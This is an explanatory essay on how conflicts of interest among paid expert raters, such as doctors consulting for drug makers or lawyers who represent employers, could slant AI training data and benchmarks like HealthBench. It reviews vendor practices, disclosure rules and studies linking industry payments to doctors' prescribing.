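# Conflicts of interest among the experts who rate and train AI models

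## Expert raters and conflicts of interest: the background

Expert raters are people with professional training, such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, whom AI companies pay to write example answers, compare or grade the answers of AI models, or write the grading criteria. Developers use this work to shape how a model answers during post-training, the stage after it has learned from bulk text. Some of these experts have other ties. For example, a heart specialist who grades medical answers may also consult for a company whose drug appears in them. People in medicine have argued for decades over how much such ties influence the judgement of doctors who prescribe drugs or write treatment guidelines. The same question now arises for doctors who grade a model that millions of people may consult.

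### The work and the market

Many experts come to the work through a vendor, a company that recruits professionals and sells their output to AI laboratories. One of the largest is Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruiting platform. Judging by *Healthcare & Clinical Experts*, Mercor's recruiting page for clinicians, experts mainly produce three things. They write model answers, which are the replies a good doctor would give. They compare answers from the AI model and pick the better one, and developers call the records of these choices preference data. They also write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading the answers to one question or a class of questions.

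In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, CNN's Hadas Gold described the work of one rater, Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao questions the model about situations she has met in her own practice and steps in when an answer strikes her as misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Vendors want raters who are close to practice. Mercor, in *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, asks for a current licence and ongoing or recent clinical work. In *Asset & Wealth Management Expert*, it asks asset managers to write investment cases "from your own mandate or book". People who are still that close to their profession are also the most likely to have paying clients, employers and consulting contracts in it.

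Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four in five of them in the United States. It was paying contractors $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure repeated in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By July 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, Lora Kelley reported in a New York Times article that also ran in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). These totals cover all the contractors Mercor recruits, including comedians, and do not show how many are doctors or lawyers. The July figure is a little over $130 per contractor per day, so on average the contractors either work short hours or earn well below the rates that vendors advertise to specialists.

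Hourly rates for expert raters are high. Mercor offers cardiologists $130 to $180. In July, InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) described a Mercor listing that offered financial advisers $90 to $150. Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* lists rates from $55 to above $150, and in October 2026 Bloomberg reported offers of up to $400 to civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

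### From a rating to a model's behaviour

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot which of two drugs to take for a heart condition, and treatment guidelines accept both. The model produces two equally accurate and clear answers, one recommending drug A and the other drug B. A cardiologist who consults for the maker of drug A has to choose the better answer, and she picks the one recommending drug A.

Her choice becomes one record in the preference data. Developers use many thousands of these records to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a rater would find an answer. In the usual set-up, the reward model gives every answer a score, and the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters split evenly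 between two otherwise equal answers, the fitted gap is zero. If one rater in five always picks drug A while the rest still split evenly, drug A is preferred in 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap becomes ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in its favour.

The main model then answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cardiologist takes no part in this step. Her judgement remains only as a difference between scores, which the reward model may apply to patients and phrasings that no rater saw.

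With a rubric, developers don't need to train a reward model first, because an automated grader applies the expert's criteria directly. One large example is HealthBench, a public test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI worked on it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, TechRound reports. The doctors' rubrics for its 5,000 conversations contain 48,562 criteria, each worth up to ten points or a penalty. A grader based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from the same year, scores the answers.

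HealthBench is a test, but the same kind of marking can also be used to train models. *Health-SCORE* (2026) does this for medical questions. The model writes several answers to one question, and a judge model checks each answer against every chosen criterion. Software adds up the results and compares each answer's total with the others. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

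How much a model learns from this varies. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 general instruction-following prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each. The mean rubric score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 in the version of the model that the researchers selected. This gain is small and probably overstated, since they measured it on the same prompts they had used to make the selection. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and fact. A criterion that favours a drug concerns content, so it may not carry over directly into the model's behaviour. But once an expert has written a criterion, applying it again costs very little. The automated grading for all 50 training steps cost about $12.

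A rubric can be slanted without containing anything false. Suppose patients take drug A once a day and drug B twice. A criterion that awards five points for mentioning convenient dosing is accurate and clinically sensible, but each time the grader applies it, it favors answers that recommend drug A.

Model answers mostly influence an AI model through training that teaches it to reproduce them, but they can also shape the rubrics used to grade its responses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write rubrics for medical and scientific questions from reference answers. Each rubric had 7 to 20 items, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Under that method, an expert whose reference answer recommends drug A could influence the grading criteria without writing any of them.

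### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a person's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is what the judgement should serve, in this case the health of the patient who asks. A secondary interest is anything else the judge stands to gain, in this case the consulting fee. The distinction comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, and medicine's most widely used definition, from a 2009 US Institute of Medicine report, builds on it. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) point out in *Understanding “interests”* that Thompson did not think secondary interests illegitimate. Wanting to earn a living or a good name is an ordinary part of professional life, but it becomes a problem when it compromises the primary interest or appears to.

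Because the definition describes a risk, the cardiologist has a conflict of interest from the day she signs the consulting contract, even if the contract never changes her ratings. Lawyers seem to find this easier to accept than doctors do. Wiersma and colleagues write that lawyers treat a conflict as a structural matter they can manage without shame, whereas doctors may take the term as a reflection on their character.

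A rater might favour drug A for reasons other than a conflict of interest. She might misread the dose in the other answer, an error that a second reader would probably notice. She might know too little about the condition to judge, which a qualifying test could reveal. Conflicted raters, however, may be highly skilled, since companies have good reason to choose consultants who know the field well. She might also prefer drug A on the evidence, with nothing to gain, while an equally honest colleague prefers drug B. Such disagreements tend to cancel out over many raters, but the effect of a shared interest does not, because it pushes their ratings in the same direction. Finally, she might set out to corrupt the model, which would be sabotage. A conflict of interest can affect her ratings without any such intent, because she can be entirely sincere and still find the case for drug A a little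 more persuasive than she otherwise would.

A rater's primary interest may be less obvious than it looks. A doctor at the bedside has a patient, while a doctor grading answers has instructions from a vendor working for a laboratory. Wiersma and colleagues discuss a similar confusion in medicine, using an example from the philosopher Christopher Mayes. An Australian IVF company's code of conduct told doctors that their primary responsibility was to the company and its shareholders. Mayes deplores this, and argues that the idea of a conflict of interest stops making sense if nobody can tell which of a doctor's interests comes first. Wiersma and colleagues reply that two obligations can conflict without either ranking above the other. Their reply seems right for rating work, where a laboratory might want a brief, agreeable answer and a patient might need a complete one. Still, on questions of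 health, law or savings, the user's interest has a good claim to come first, since the laboratory presumably wanted a professional in order to judge what would serve the user.

### The interests a rater may have

Payments from industry are the most familiar kind of conflict of interest. They include consulting and speaking fees, paid board seats and shares in a company. The cardiologist in the two-drug example is a medical case. Payments to doctors in the United States are unusually visible because Open Payments, a public federal database searchable by doctor's name, lists what drug and device makers pay physicians and some other clinicians. No comparable register covers the clients of lawyers.

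Ties to an employer or a client matter more in law and finance. For example, a lawyer who defends companies against claims by their workers might grade answers on whether a delivery driver is an employee or an independent contractor. On some facts, either answer is defensible. Mercor recruits lawyers for such questions, where regulatory guidance is unsettled or several interpretations are defensible. The lawyer's clients would benefit from a model that tended to answer "contractor", since drivers who consulted it might never bring a claim.

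A comparable case in finance might be a portfolio manager at a firm that sells actively managed funds. He writes a rubric for a question about retirement savings and gives more points for discussing a fund manager's record than for discussing fees. In *Wealth Management & Asset Management Expert*, Mercor seeks rubric authors with at least five years at an institution such as BlackRock, Morgan Stanley or JPMorgan, but does not specify whether they should have left. The difference matters because a current employee has a salary at stake, while a former employee's bias may come from little more than habits of thought.

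A professional interest is a stake in the income, standing or survival of one's own occupation or specialty, and it can exist without payment from any company. In medicine, *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) cites a systematic review that found 22 studies of how panel members' specialty or profession affected their judgements. Panel members who performed a procedure themselves tended to judge it appropriate in more situations. This may reflect self-interest, or people who perform a procedure may know better what it can do. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for deciding between these explanations.

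Raters also have a professional stake that guideline panels did not, because the model may compete with them. In July, InvestmentNews described advisers who grade a chatbot's retirement plans as being paid to help build their possible replacement. A criterion that rewards the model for sending the user to a human professional could protect the user, the profession, or both, and nobody could tell which from its wording.

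Some experts are attached to a theory or treatment of their own. A researcher who spent fifteen years showing that drug A works has something to lose if a model recommends drug B, even if drug A's maker never paid them.

The last kind, dependence on whoever pays for the rating, comes from the work itself. Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of data workers for a feature in The Verge (summarised by Longreads and available in Chinese in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Nearly all of those who had worked for Mercor told him that as projects went on, the requirements grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. Managers removed people who could not keep up. One worker took a later project that paid $8 an hour less for harder tasks. A rater in that position has a reason to give whatever rating a supervisor will accept. The pressure is probably weaker on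 a cardiologist with her own practice than on the writers and unemployed graduates who feature prominently in Dzieza's account.

Dzieza also found that managers referred to the laboratory only as "the client". This secrecy makes it harder for a rater to favour a particular laboratory, but it also means that a lawyer who is suing or defending the laboratory may have no way of knowing they have a conflict to report.

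### Whether non-financial interests should count

Few people dispute that money can create a conflict of interest, but scholars of medical ethics have long disagreed about whether loyalty to a specialty, belief in a theory or hope of promotion should also count. Marc Rodwin, a legal scholar, argues that they should not. He says the law regulates only financial conflicts, and a person can avoid or end those fairly easily, unlike an intellectual commitment. He thinks the wider definition confuses people and has little practical use. Other critics, including Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy, worry that if beliefs, relationships and personal attributes count, everyone will have a conflict and no institution will be able to manage them all. They also worry that attention will shift away from money, and that committees may begin to discriminate against people for who they are or what they believe.

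This account of the debate comes from Wiersma and colleagues, who take the opposing side. They hold that non-financial interests strongly influence behaviour, and they cite writers who think reputation and prestige may be stronger influences than money. They add that financial and non-financial interests are often intertwined. For example, the maker of drug A has good reason to invite the researcher who championed it as a speaker. They concede that there is less empirical research on non-financial interests than on payments.

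A laboratory can look for cardiologists whom the maker of drug A does not pay, but it cannot find one with no stake in cardiology. Rodwin is therefore right if the question is whom to exclude. But averaging ratings will not remove the effect of an interest that every qualified rater shares, and neither will leaving that interest out of the definition. It seems better to count both kinds of interest as conflicts and to expect different remedies for them. Exclusion or disclosure may suit a consulting fee, while a professional interest calls for raters from outside the specialty.

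### Why the two-drug example is the hard case

If the cardiologist had preferred an answer with a dangerous dose, another doctor could have pointed out the error and overruled her. In the two-drug example, guidelines accept both drugs, so a reviewer checking for mistakes would pass either answer. Her choice of drug A doesn't reveal a bias either, because a colleague with no ties might well have chosen the same. Any slant would exist only in the pattern across many choices.

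Such a pattern can be hard to detect among the ordinary disagreements between doctors. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's marks on HealthBench agreed with physicians' marks about as much as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder. That is a reasonable standard for an automated grader, but a grader could meet it and still lean modestly towards drug A, since a lean that small could fit within the normal spread of medical opinion.

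A model biased toward drug A can harm patients even when guidelines treat drug A and an alternative as equals. The two drugs can differ in price, side effects and how well they suit someone with failing kidneys, and an open-minded doctor would weigh these differences for each patient. A biased model's answers would be slightly skewed for everyone who asked. This might not harm a given patient, but the maker of drug A would gain sales it had not earned on the merits, and patients would have no way to notice the bias.

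No published study appears to have compared expert raters' outside interests with the ratings they gave. The data needed to do so exist for doctors in the United States. Vendors know who the doctors are because they check their licences, someone holds the ratings, and the Open Payments database records what drug and device companies pay doctors. Until someone links these records, the evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns people, and comes from documents published by laboratories and vendors, records of how doctors, lawyers and financial professionals act when they have something to gain, and controlled experiments on experts. The rest concerns models and data. Theory and training experiments bear on whether a slant among a few raters would affect a model's answers, and statistical analysis of ratings bears on whether anyone could detect that slant.

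## What laboratories and data vendors publish about their raters

Laboratories and data vendors publish a good deal about their raters' qualifications but very little about whom else the raters work for. The evidence here is a small sample of five evaluations that experts built in medicine, law and finance, along with the job listings, worker terms and policies of one vendor, Mercor. The evaluations' developers report how many experts took part, what qualifications they had and occasionally something about their pay. The developers' main descriptions of recruitment do not cover outside ties or recusal (withdrawing someone from a decision in which they have an interest).

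### The doctors behind three medical evaluations

The 262 doctors who worked on HealthBench covered 49 languages and 26 specialties, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Of these, 186 also graded model answers against the benchmark's criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 of their judgements. The graders are all anonymised, so nobody outside OpenAI can use the grading data to look up a doctor's ties.

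OpenAI has since made much wider use of its doctors. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers, an average of about 2,700 each. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and other evaluation criteria. The company lists the network's countries, languages and specialties, but not what the doctors earn or who else pays them.

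OpenAI's network of 260 doctors covers 26 specialties, an average of ten doctors per specialty. OpenAI does not publish the actual distribution, but questions about heart drugs could depend on a handful of cardiologists. If two or three of them had consulting contracts, they would be a sizeable share of that group, despite the size of the whole network.

HealthBench Professional is a later test of 525 cases built around questions from clinicians. Doctors wrote its conversations and rubrics, and other doctors adjudicated them in several stages, OpenAI told Fierce Healthcare in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Becker's Physician Leadership points out in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that OpenAI built the benchmark and then tested its own models on it. A version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0, against 47.0 for Anthropic's Claude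 Opus 4.7. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but the doctors who wrote the rubrics may have interests of a different kind, in the drugs and procedures that the rubrics reward.

The fullest account comes from a Chinese paper, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of 2,500 cases that 141 doctors wrote and checked for the technology company Alibaba. The paper breaks the doctors down by rank. In the largest group, for example, 100 attending physicians wrote cases and 19 more senior doctors checked them. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria, many of which refer to medical details such as specific drugs and doses.

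A second doctor reviewed every case. Senior clinicians also audited about a fifth of the cases left after an initial screening, checking for clinical correctness, necessity, internal consistency and agreement with guidelines. These checks are sensible, but a criterion that favoured drug A could pass them whenever the guidelines accept both drugs. The general criteria that guided the doctors as they wrote address commercial influence on the model with a rule against steering users towards particular hospitals or clinics. Zheng and colleagues describe no similar rule for the doctors themselves.

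Zheng and colleagues publish enough to estimate the hourly cost of the work. Writing took about 8 hours for an easy case, 12 for a medium one and 16 for a hard one, and checking added two to four hours per case. For 900 easy, 800 medium and 800 hard cases, the total is roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours. The whole job cost about RMB 1.6 million, or some RMB 40 to 46 (around $6) an hour. The true figure could be quite different, since they give the cost only as an order of magnitude and keep the vendors' contract terms confidential.

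### Law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,100 legal and financial tasks that 182 professionals wrote for Scale AI, a data vendor. The lawyers all hold a JD, the standard US law degree, or a foreign equivalent. The finance experts needed a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. The tasks concern 114 countries and dependencies, but the paper does not report which countries the experts practise in, what they earned or whom they represent.

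Scale AI invited the experts to contribute questions that they or their colleagues would care about, or that they receive from clients. The same expert then wrote the rubric for the answer. A lawyer who defends employers could therefore supply both an employer's question and the standard for a good reply. A second expert in the field reviewed and edited each task. Independent experts later judged whether the criteria were well constructed, accurate and relevant, and agreed with 93.9% of them. This suggests that errors are uncommon, but an accurate criterion can still favor one side of a dispute.

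The chip maker NVIDIA built *ProfBench*, a smaller test covering physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) report that an unnamed vendor recruited 38 experts from eight countries. The experts were working professionals, and their hourly pay was often higher than full-time jobs in their fields offer. They had to pass a test of their knowledge and their understanding of the task.

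To keep the questions varied, NVIDIA let each expert contribute at most five tasks. This also limits how much one person's interests could shape the test. But the limit is fairly loose in finance. Only 20 of the 80 tasks are in that field, so one banker could have written a quarter of those 20.

| Evaluation | Experts | Qualifications | Countries | Pay | Outside ties or recusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
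| HealthBench and HealthBench Professional: OpenAI on its physician network | More than 260 doctors | 26 specialties | 60 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ClinConsensus: Zheng and colleagues | 141 doctors wrote and checked cases | Medical ranks; cases span 36 specialties | China | Total cost only, about RMB 1.6 million | Not mentioned |
| PRBench: Akyürek and colleagues | 182 lawyers and finance professionals | Law degree; or master's, CFA or six years' experience | Given for the tasks, not the experts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
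| ProfBench: Wang and colleagues | 38 professionals, including scientists | Relevant degree and work experience | 8 | Described as high, no figure | Not mentioned in the recruitment section |

Researchers do worry about bias when the grader is a model. Wang and colleagues measure how far each automated judge favours particular AI models' answers. For each model's answers, they subtract the human expert's mark from the judge's mark on every criterion and average the differences. A judge whose averages vary widely between models loses points. The method treats the human marks as correct, so it cannot reveal bias in the humans. If the experts favoured one model's answers, an impartial judge would appear biased against that model.

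People who audit evaluations may not check annotators' conflicts of interest either. *InclusionMed* (2026) screened 388 candidate medical benchmarks against six criteria, including trustworthiness. For that criterion, the reviewers examined where the data came from, how experts annotated it, and whether the scoring had a sound medical or professional basis. They excluded benchmarks generated entirely by AI. The description of the criterion does not mention the annotators' interests.

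### What a vendor asks of its experts

Mercor's job listings show which experts laboratories want and what applicants have to prove. In *US & UK-Based Labor & Employment Lawyers*, Mercor offers $225 to $250 an hour for work on legal and workplace policy scenarios. Applicants have their work history checked and take a short interview about their expertise. The listing contains no question about current clients.

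Mercor names the law firms it would like applicants to come from, including Littler, Seyfarth Shaw and Ogletree Deakins, which are known for representing employers. It also wants experience in advising on corporate workplace policies. Lawyers at such firms know employment law well, which is a good reason to recruit them. But if most of the people grading answers about dismissal or overtime have spent their careers advising employers, they may share a view of what a sensible answer looks like. Including a few lawyers who represent workers might balance this.

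In its listing for a *Government & Public Policy Expert*, Mercor offers $50 to $60 an hour to people who write and grade tasks on regulation, public spending and legislation. It welcomes civil servants and staff from trade associations, advocacy organisations and companies' government affairs teams. These people understand how rules get made, partly because many of them are paid to influence the result. An employee of a trade association that is fighting a proposed rule on drug prices could grade a model's analysis of that rule, and nothing in the listing requires the employee to mention the connection.

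Both listings state that the work will not involve confidential information from any employer, client or institution. This protects an employer's information, but the employer's interests can influence a rating even if the rater shares none of it.

Mercor's contract terms deal mainly with its own business. A September 2025 version of its *Worker Terms of Service* contains a non-circumvention clause. For two years after an engagement ends, a worker may not do paid or unpaid work for anyone Mercor introduced without Mercor's written consent. Workers must also discuss pay only through Mercor. The clause could reduce one possible conflict of interest, because a rater has less reason to please a laboratory that cannot readily hire her. However, its stated purpose is to protect Mercor's customer relationships, and it does not cover outside ties such as a cardiologist's contract with a drug company.

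Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* allow workers to say publicly that they have contracted for Mercor and to describe the work in general terms. The policies forbid them to name a client online, describe client-specific work or post material from completed tasks.

Laboratories and vendors may have rules on outside interests that they don't publish. Mercor's public index of worker documentation lists pages on background checks, contracts, referrals and the use of AI tools, but none with a title about conflicts of interest. A rule could still appear in an individual contract, an onboarding form or the instructions for a single project. OpenAI could ask all its doctors for a yearly declaration of interests without announcing it. An outsider cannot tell from the public documents whether such rules exist or whether anyone follows them.

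### Why secrecy about the client cuts both ways

Hiding the laboratory's name keeps raters from favouring that company and also makes it harder for others to influence a particular model. A drug company might find cardiologists on LinkedIn who have worked for Mercor, but it would struggle to learn which of them grade answers for which laboratory.

Raters who don't know the name of the vendor's client cannot declare a tie to it. Law firms normally check a new client's name against their existing clients and opponents, which they can't do without the name. The vendor knows the name and could do the check itself, but only if it asked each lawyer about her clients and investments. Her duty of confidentiality may prevent her from naming those clients.

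A vendor can keep the laboratory's name secret and still ask raters about their ties to the subject of a question. When the cardiologist compares an answer recommending drug A with one recommending drug B, she can see both drugs' names. She could disclose that she consults for the maker of drug A without knowing whose model wrote the answers. Confidentiality might therefore explain why a vendor doesn't ask about ties to AI companies, but it doesn't explain a failure to ask about ties to drug companies, employers or fund managers.

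It also makes declarations elsewhere less complete. If the cardiologist writes a journal article about AI in heart medicine and the journal asks her to list relevant payments, she could name Mercor. But Mercor's internet policy, read literally, would stop her from naming the laboratory in an article published online, even though that is probably the name readers would most want to know.

### What public registers leave out

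The Open Payments register covers makers of drugs, devices, biological products and medical supplies that US public health programmes pay for. General AI laboratories and data vendors are not normally such companies, so their fees to doctors do not normally appear in it. A cardiologist who worked five hours a week for 50 weeks at the $130 to $180 an hour that Mercor offers would earn $32,500 to $45,000. A drug company has to report buying the same doctor a $20 lunch, but the register would usually show none of the income from Mercor.

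Researchers used payment records to link about $60 million in payments between 2017 and 2023 to AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that reads scans. Some 46,000 doctors received the money, an average of about $1,300 each over the seven years. The total excludes fees for grading or training a general chatbot, which could be much larger for an individual doctor.

For the two-drug example, the more serious problem is that outsiders cannot match the payments in the register to the ratings, because Zheng and colleagues, like the publishers of the HealthBench grading data, protect doctors' privacy by withholding their identities. Even with a full list of names, the US register would be little help for most of the 60 countries in OpenAI's network.

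Laboratories can also have ties to the companies whose products their models discuss. When OpenAI released HealthBench, it was working with the drug maker Sanofi on a tool to speed up recruitment for clinical trials, Fierce Healthcare reported. There is no sign that this affected the benchmark. But a register of payments to doctors would not cover such a business relationship, so a full account of who stands to gain would have to include the laboratory as well as its raters.

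### What documentation standards and regulators ask

The best-known standard for describing a dataset is *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and colleagues (2021). It includes questions about who created the dataset and for whom, who funded it, who took part in collecting the data and how they were compensated. A laboratory could answer all of these for the cardiologist, including her hourly fee, and readers would still not know about drug A. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman (2018), covers more of the annotators' backgrounds, including age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training, on the grounds that these affect how people label language. The same reasoning seems to apply to who pays them, but the standard has no item for that.

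Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Providers of these systems must manage how they collect, annotate and label data. They must also examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. A bias towards one drug that harmed patients could plausibly count. A provider that suspected such a bias might then need to look at the outside ties of the doctors who labelled its data, but the article does not specifically require it to ask annotators about their interests.

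General-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, come under Article 53 and Annex XI. Their developers must document where their data came from, how they obtained and selected it, and what methods they used to detect identifiable biases. They give this documentation to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it. Again, they are not specifically required to document annotators' outside interests.

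The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on computer-assisted detection devices in radiology, which use software to mark suspicious areas on scans. Manufacturers often test this software against doctors' readings of the same images. The FDA recommends that they report how many doctors produced these reference readings and describe the doctors' qualifications, experience and instructions. The recommended details also include the clinical information the doctors had and the criteria they used, but not their financial ties.

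A separate FDA regulation, 21 CFR Part 54, requires a company that submits certain clinical studies to disclose specified financial interests of the investigators, including payments above $25,000 from the study's sponsor, not counting the cost of the study itself. The rule covers investigators directly involved in treating or evaluating research subjects, so a doctor who only labels stored scans may fall outside it. Because the rule concerns ties to the sponsor and the product under study, a doctor who helped test one company's software while consulting for its competitor would generally have nothing to disclose.

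## Observational studies of drug company payments, prescribing and guidelines

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on experts with outside interests, because researchers can match registers of what companies pay individual doctors to insurance claims that show what those doctors prescribe. Nobody outside the laboratories and vendors can do the same for people who rate AI answers. The weakness of the medical evidence is that researchers did not choose which doctors the companies paid. If paid doctors prescribe more of a drug, the payment may have changed their choices, or the company may have paid doctors who already liked the drug.

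### How much companies pay, and to whom

*Data Overview*, a page from CMS, the federal agency that runs the Open Payments register, shows that 1,833 companies reported payments worth $14.67 billion for 2025. Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* describes this as a record, up from about $13.2 billion in 2024. Nearly two thirds of the money went to research, and $3.92 billion was general payments, which include consulting fees, speaking fees and meals. About 668,000 physicians and 362,000 other clinicians have payment records for 2025.

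These totals give a poor idea of what an ordinary doctor receives. In *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type*, Sayed, Ross and colleagues (2024) added up payments other than research funding, royalties and licence fees from August 2013 to the end of 2022. Companies paid $12.13 billion to 57% of the country's 1.4 million eligible physicians. The mean was about $8,400 per eligible physician, but the median physician received $48 over the whole period. The top 0.1%, some 1,450 people, averaged nearly $2 million each and received almost a quarter of the money.

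Cardiologists receive more than most doctors. The median cardiologist got $1,764 (less than $200 a year), a quarter got more than $10,570, and the top 0.1% averaged about $3.2 million. If a laboratory recruited ten US cardiologists at random, about seven would probably have received something over those years, and two or three would have received more than $10,000. The two drugs linked to the most money were Xarelto, at $176 million, and Eliquis, at $103 million. Doctors often prescribe these rival blood thinners for the same heart condition, so the two-drug example resembles a choice doctors actually make.

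### Meals and prescribing

Meals make up roughly 80% of the payments that companies report. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such small payments are associated with differences in prescribing. It covers 279,669 doctors who prescribed for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly serves older people. The study looks at the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes where doctors can pick from several similar products. The doctors received 63,524 payments connected with these four drugs in the last five months of 2013. Meals made up 95% of these payments and were worth less than $20 on average.

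Doctors who had accepted even one meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over its alternatives than doctors who had accepted none. DeJong and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios, which can make a small change in a rare choice look large. The last column of the table converts them into shares of prescriptions, using the average share as a rough baseline.

| Promoted drug | Class | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio for doctors with one meal | Approximate share implied |
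|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | Statins | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol | Cardioselective beta-blockers | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan | ACE inhibitors and ARBs (blood pressure drugs) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine | SSRI and SNRI antidepressants | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The shares rose by about one to two percentage points. Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs at still higher rates.

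DeJong and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, including specialty, region, practice size and how often each doctor prescribed brand-name drugs in general, as TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals* reports. A general preference for brand-name drugs therefore can't easily explain the result, but a preference for one particular brand could. The payment records also begin only in August 2013, while the prescriptions cover the whole year, so many of the prescriptions came before any recorded meal. A sales representative might have brought lunch to a doctor who had been prescribing rosuvastatin since January. DeJong and colleagues say that they found an association, not cause and effect.

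Many other studies have found much the same thing. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 separate analyses, 89 of which found more prescribing among doctors who received payments. Thirty studies found this in every analysis, and the other six had mixed results. In 25 studies that looked for it, larger or more frequent payments went with more prescribing.

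This agreement is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem. Mitchell and colleagues judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias, and researchers may have left some null results unpublished. If companies tend to pay doctors who already favour their drugs, nearly every study that compares paid doctors with unpaid ones will find a link, whether or not payments affect prescribing.

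### Whether payments change prescribing or follow it

This problem is called reverse causation, meaning that the prescribing leads to the payment. Companies have an obvious reason to court doctors who write many prescriptions, and there are signs that they do. In a 2025 study of multiple sclerosis drugs, neurologists who wrote more prescriptions were more likely to receive every type of payment, according to the Drugs.com report *Industry Payments Common Among Neurologists Prescribing MS Drugs*. Neurologists who received payments were also somewhat more likely to prescribe the paying company's drugs (odds ratio 1.13).

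Reverse causation could also explain why larger payments go with more prescribing, since a company that pays doctors according to how much they prescribe would produce the same pattern. Researchers often treat such a pattern as a sign of cause and effect because a stronger dose should have a stronger effect. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a 2026 review of opioid and other painkiller prescribing, covers eight studies that measured how much or how often companies paid, and prescribing rose with payment. The review treats this as support for a causal reading but not proof, because companies may target clinicians with high volumes or many patients.

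Doctors also choose whether to accept a lunch or a speaking fee. Economists measured how much physicians value their own gain against other people's and found that 18% were altruistic, meaning they put significantly less weight on themselves. The others received about $1,775 a year more from industry, roughly double what the altruistic doctors received. Doctors who are readier to accept payments might also prescribe differently for reasons unrelated to any single payment.

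Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, studied cancer patients on Medicare between 2014 and 2019 and compared each doctor with herself. They examined four kinds of prescription that were hard to justify. Guidelines discouraged two of them: denosumab, a bone drug, for one stage of prostate cancer, and growth factors that boost white blood cells, for chemotherapy patients with a low risk of infection. The third was nab-paclitaxel, a newer form of the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel that costs much more and works no better in breast or lung cancer. The fourth was any of several branded drugs when a cheaper equivalent was on sale.

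For each patient, the researchers checked whether the oncologist had received anything from the drug's maker in connection with that drug in the year before the diagnosis. Most of the sums were small, with medians between $60 and $156. The researchers estimated the difference in two ways. One compared paid with unpaid oncologists, adjusting for the year and for patients' age, other illnesses and neighbourhood income. The other compared each oncologist's paid periods with the same oncologist's unpaid periods.

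| Treatment | Patients given it, oncologist unpaid | Patients given it, oncologist paid | Difference between oncologists, in percentage points | Difference within the same oncologist, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab | 31.4% | 49.5% | +17.5 | +7.4 (2.5 to 12.2) |
| Growth factors | 26.6% | 32.1% | +5.8 | +0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| Nab-paclitaxel | 7.3% | 15.1% | +7.6 | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
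| Branded drugs | 88.3% | 83.5% | −4.6 | +1.2 (−6.0 to 8.5) |

Most of the gap in prescribing between oncologists who receive payments and those who don't disappears when each oncologist is compared only with herself. A little over two fifths of the gap remains for denosumab, less than a quarter for nab-paclitaxel, and almost none for growth factors. Much of the ordinary link between payment and prescribing therefore seems to come from lasting differences between the two groups of doctors. Still, two of the four differences in prescribing remain clearly above zero, and one of those is substantial.

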